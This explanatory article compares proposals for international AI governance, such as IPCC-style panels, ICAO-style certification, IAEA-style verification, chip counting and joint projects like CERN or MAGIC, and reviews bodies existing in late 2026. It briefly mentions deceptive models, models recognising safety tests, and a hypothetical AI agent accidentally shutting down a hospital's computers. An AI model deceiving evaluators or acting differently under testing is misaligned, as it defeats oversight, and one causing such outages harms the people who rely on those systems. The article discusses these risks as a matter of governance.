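|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to summarise; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | Civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Slow standard-setting; persuading countries to join |
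| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI safe | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, did not claim this was the best way to divide the work.

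### Agreeing on the science

The IPCC has scientists summarise published studies and does no research of its own. Governments then approve the main summary line by line, but can make only changes that fit the underlying report. Their approval makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. The method would be harder to apply to AI. One IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas in 2023 Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. An IPCC cycle also takes five to seven years, during which developers would replace their models many times.

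Two panels already summarise the science of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors, chairs the first, which writes the International AI Safety Report. The report grew out of a summit in Britain in November 2023, and about 100 experts contribute to it. More than 30 countries nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what it says. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them, so it keeps up with AI much better than an IPCC assessment could.

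The United Nations has a newer panel of 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 although the United States voted against. The panel's first publication came out on 1 July and covers seven subjects, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

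The panel's work informs a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) proposes that the new co-chairs use the panel's findings to structure the next dialogue. The panel can't make rules, and the dialogue is a place for governments to talk.

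Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both scientific independence and governments' trust to keep its authority. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel can be as neutral as the UN claims, because questions such as how a country should attract AI investment are political. His criticism applies less to narrower questions, such as whether a model can recognise a safety test.

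Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. This should keep the two from contradicting each other by accident, but a government that thinks he exaggerates the danger may dismiss both.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by a 1944 treaty, sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation that nearly every country accepts. National regulators apply them to their own airlines, and ICAO audits the regulators. ICAO can't ground an airline, so other countries impose the penalty for weak regulation.

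In May 2021, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want to treat AI similarly. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work in four steps:

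1. The organization sets minimum standards in consultation with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organization checks whether the country has adopted the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
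4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.

The organization could require these trade bans as a condition of certification. Normally each country hopes others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a country that declined to punish would risk its own access to the market. But if one very large market left, others might follow and the scheme could collapse.

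A small country that couldn't afford an expert regulator could ask the organization to inspect its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself. Large countries would do their own inspections, which would keep their developers' secrets away from foreign officials. But the organization might then lack information it needs to set a sensible computing threshold. For example, the US government might not tell it that an American company had found a way to train models ten times more efficiently.

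The plan would work best on countries that would lose more from being shut out of a market than the market would lose by excluding them. Mexico's airlines depend on flights to the United States, but few countries could easily give up American AI. The United States would probably fail the standard today, because it has no federal law that licenses frontier developers. It is also unlikely to accept an international audit. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

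Customs officers would also struggle to enforce a ban on goods whose producers used uncertified AI. They can tell which airline a plane belongs to, but not whether a furniture maker planned its deliveries with an uncertified chatbot. A ban limited to AI models and services would be easier to enforce. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also praises the aviation and shipping agencies but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions.

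Even an experienced regulator can approve a dangerous product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An international AI organization should therefore examine a sample of each regulator's decisions as well as its laws and staff.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager and colleagues, leaves out military AI, which they expect to be harder to govern. They suggest that a few major countries could start the international organization they propose and admit others later. A small group could agree faster and share more secrets, but countries that had no part in writing the rules might resent them.

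### How nuclear inspectors verify

ICAO can rely on countries to cooperate because they all want safe flights. A country that gains by cheating needs closer checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that countries without nuclear weapons do not secretly use civilian material to make them:

1. **Declaration.** The country lists its nuclear material and facilities, and reports any changes.
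2. **Inspection.** Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, review camera footage and collect dust that might contain traces of undeclared work.
3. **Finding.** The agency compares the results with the declaration. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it tries to detect any loss of that size quickly. If the country can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's board of 35 governments decides whether it has broken its agreement.
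4. **Referral.** The board reports a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

Iraq exposed a serious gap in these checks. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found nothing missing, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in buildings and at sites they did not visit. The agency learned how large this programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. It then began to use intelligence from member governments, and in 1997 it introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

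The agency did better the next time. On 7 March 2003 it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators eventually reached the same conclusion.

In North Korea, inspectors caught the violation early. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but the agency's samples indicated several batches. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspicious sites, and the board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. Better inspection would not have changed this, because other governments had no penalty they were willing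 to use that would have deterred North Korea.

Membership would be a harder problem for an AI agency than it is for nuclear inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. Two of the five, the United States and China, also have most of the leading AI developers, so an AI agency that exempted them could not inspect most of those developers.

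Rivals have sometimes inspected each other. Under a 2010 treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

### What an AI inspector could count

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody can build a bomb without one of them. Both are hard to make and leave physical traces. The nearest equivalent of a bomb in AI is a dangerous model's weights, but a thief can copy them while leaving the originals intact.

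Most proposals would therefore count the specialised chips used in training. A few companies make them, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors looking for the largest training runs could also ignore small computer rooms. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 1,000 such chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶.

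Finding chips proves very little compared with finding plutonium, because the same chips can train a model that designs viruses, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions. An inspector has to learn what the chips have been used to compute, but the developer's records of this contain its most valuable secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest that automatic monitoring might check large training runs without revealing those secrets, but nobody can yet do this reliably on the scale required.

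The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model also shrinks over time. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall like this. Someone who steals a trained model also needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it.

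Counting chips would therefore work better for an agreement to limit or pause the largest training runs than for one to prevent all dangerous models. Trager and colleagues recommend looking into a register of individually numbered chips and their owners. Governments could begin the register before agreeing on any limits, and reconstructing it later would be much harder.

### Sharing the work and the results

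Countries could also build AI together. Ho and colleagues based their proposed AI Safety Project on CERN, which twelve European countries founded in 1954 to do physics research that few of them could afford alone. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income and each have one vote. Its treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

Openness suits safety research because everyone benefits from a better way to detect a deceptive model. But openness would be reckless for a project that built frontier models, since anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards. A safety project needs access to the best models, but companies may refuse because they fear theft. The project could also draw safety researchers away from companies that need them, so Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the project and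 a company.

A group of mostly Western governments set up Intelsat, an international satellite organization, in August 1964, and it launched its first satellite less than eight months later. Members expected to use the system more received larger shares of the ownership and votes, and the United States began with about 61%. Important decisions needed votes in favour that exceeded the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed the support of partners holding about a third of the other 39%, and its partners could not pass an important decision without it.

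Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposed Intelsat in 2025 as a model for an international AI project. The model is attractive because a leading country may accept limits on its power if it keeps the largest share of the votes. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik. An American-led AI project could likewise leave China outside it and still competing to develop advanced AI.

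### One developer for the world

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organization allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member governments would stop everyone else from doing so.

| | CERN | Intelsat in its early years | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Member countries | Members, according to their use | Member countries |
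| Who votes? | Each country equally | Members, according to their share | Members, under rules still to be negotiated |
| Who can use the results? | Everyone | Paying customers | Members would share the benefits |
| Can others build a rival? | Yes | Yes | No |

A single developer would hold enormous power. If one government or a group of insiders took it over, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist them. Outsiders would also have no competing developer to compare its safety claims with, and spies would know where to look for the model weights.

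Supporters reply that power is already concentrated in a few companies, and that a race could leave one company or country far ahead with no duty to share. A joint project could require several governments to consent before it trained or used a model, and could divide control of the weights so that no country could run them alone. Without competitors, it could also delay a model for a year if there were doubts about it.

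This reply is convincing if the alternative is a single winner, but much weaker if several developers would otherwise keep one another in check under enforceable rules. How the members voted would also matter, because a country with a secure majority could use the project as its own.

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mines. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running. A joint AI project would face the same difficulty, since the leading country would have to give up the most and the others would have to trust it in the meantime.

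### What exists in December 2026

None of the existing bodies can penalise a country or company that ignores it. They differ more on the other four questions.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel and dialogue | Network of testing institutes | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | Mostly published research | Mostly published research | Models that companies submit to its members | What each government chooses to report |
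| What can it decide? | Its own findings | The panel's findings | Shared testing methods | Nothing; it carries warnings |
| Who appoints and pays it? | An independent chair leads the writers; Britain supports the staff | The General Assembly appoints the panel; the UN supports it | Each government, for its own institute | The two governments |
| Do staff and speed match? | About 100 experts; yearly editions and updates | 40 experts; first full assessment due in 2027 | Expert staff, but far more in some countries than others | No public staffing plan |

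Government testing institutes, including those of Britain and the United States, formed a network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the EU, Japan and Kenya but not China. In an early joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Such exercises are useful because a government can't rely on a foreign test until it knows that both countries measure the same thing. But the network doesn't give its members the right to demand a model from a company.

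China and the United States have begun bilateral talks on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the talks. Five days later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

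In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also told CNBC that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions, although VOA notes that no written statement from their meeting included this. On 16 November, however, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

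By mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

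Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. The US government can warn Beijing only if it knows about the accident, and no federal law clearly requires the company to report it. OpenAI took 84 days to inform Australia about the Medicare breach. After a delay that long, China might have concluded that the shutdown was a deliberate attack.

A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Technical staff who speak every week about minor incidents would be more likely to answer a call during a serious one.

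Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve given their current relations. But the United States doesn't need China's agreement to make its own companies report incidents. If Congress passed the pending seven-day reporting rule, the American staff of the channel would at least have incident information to send.
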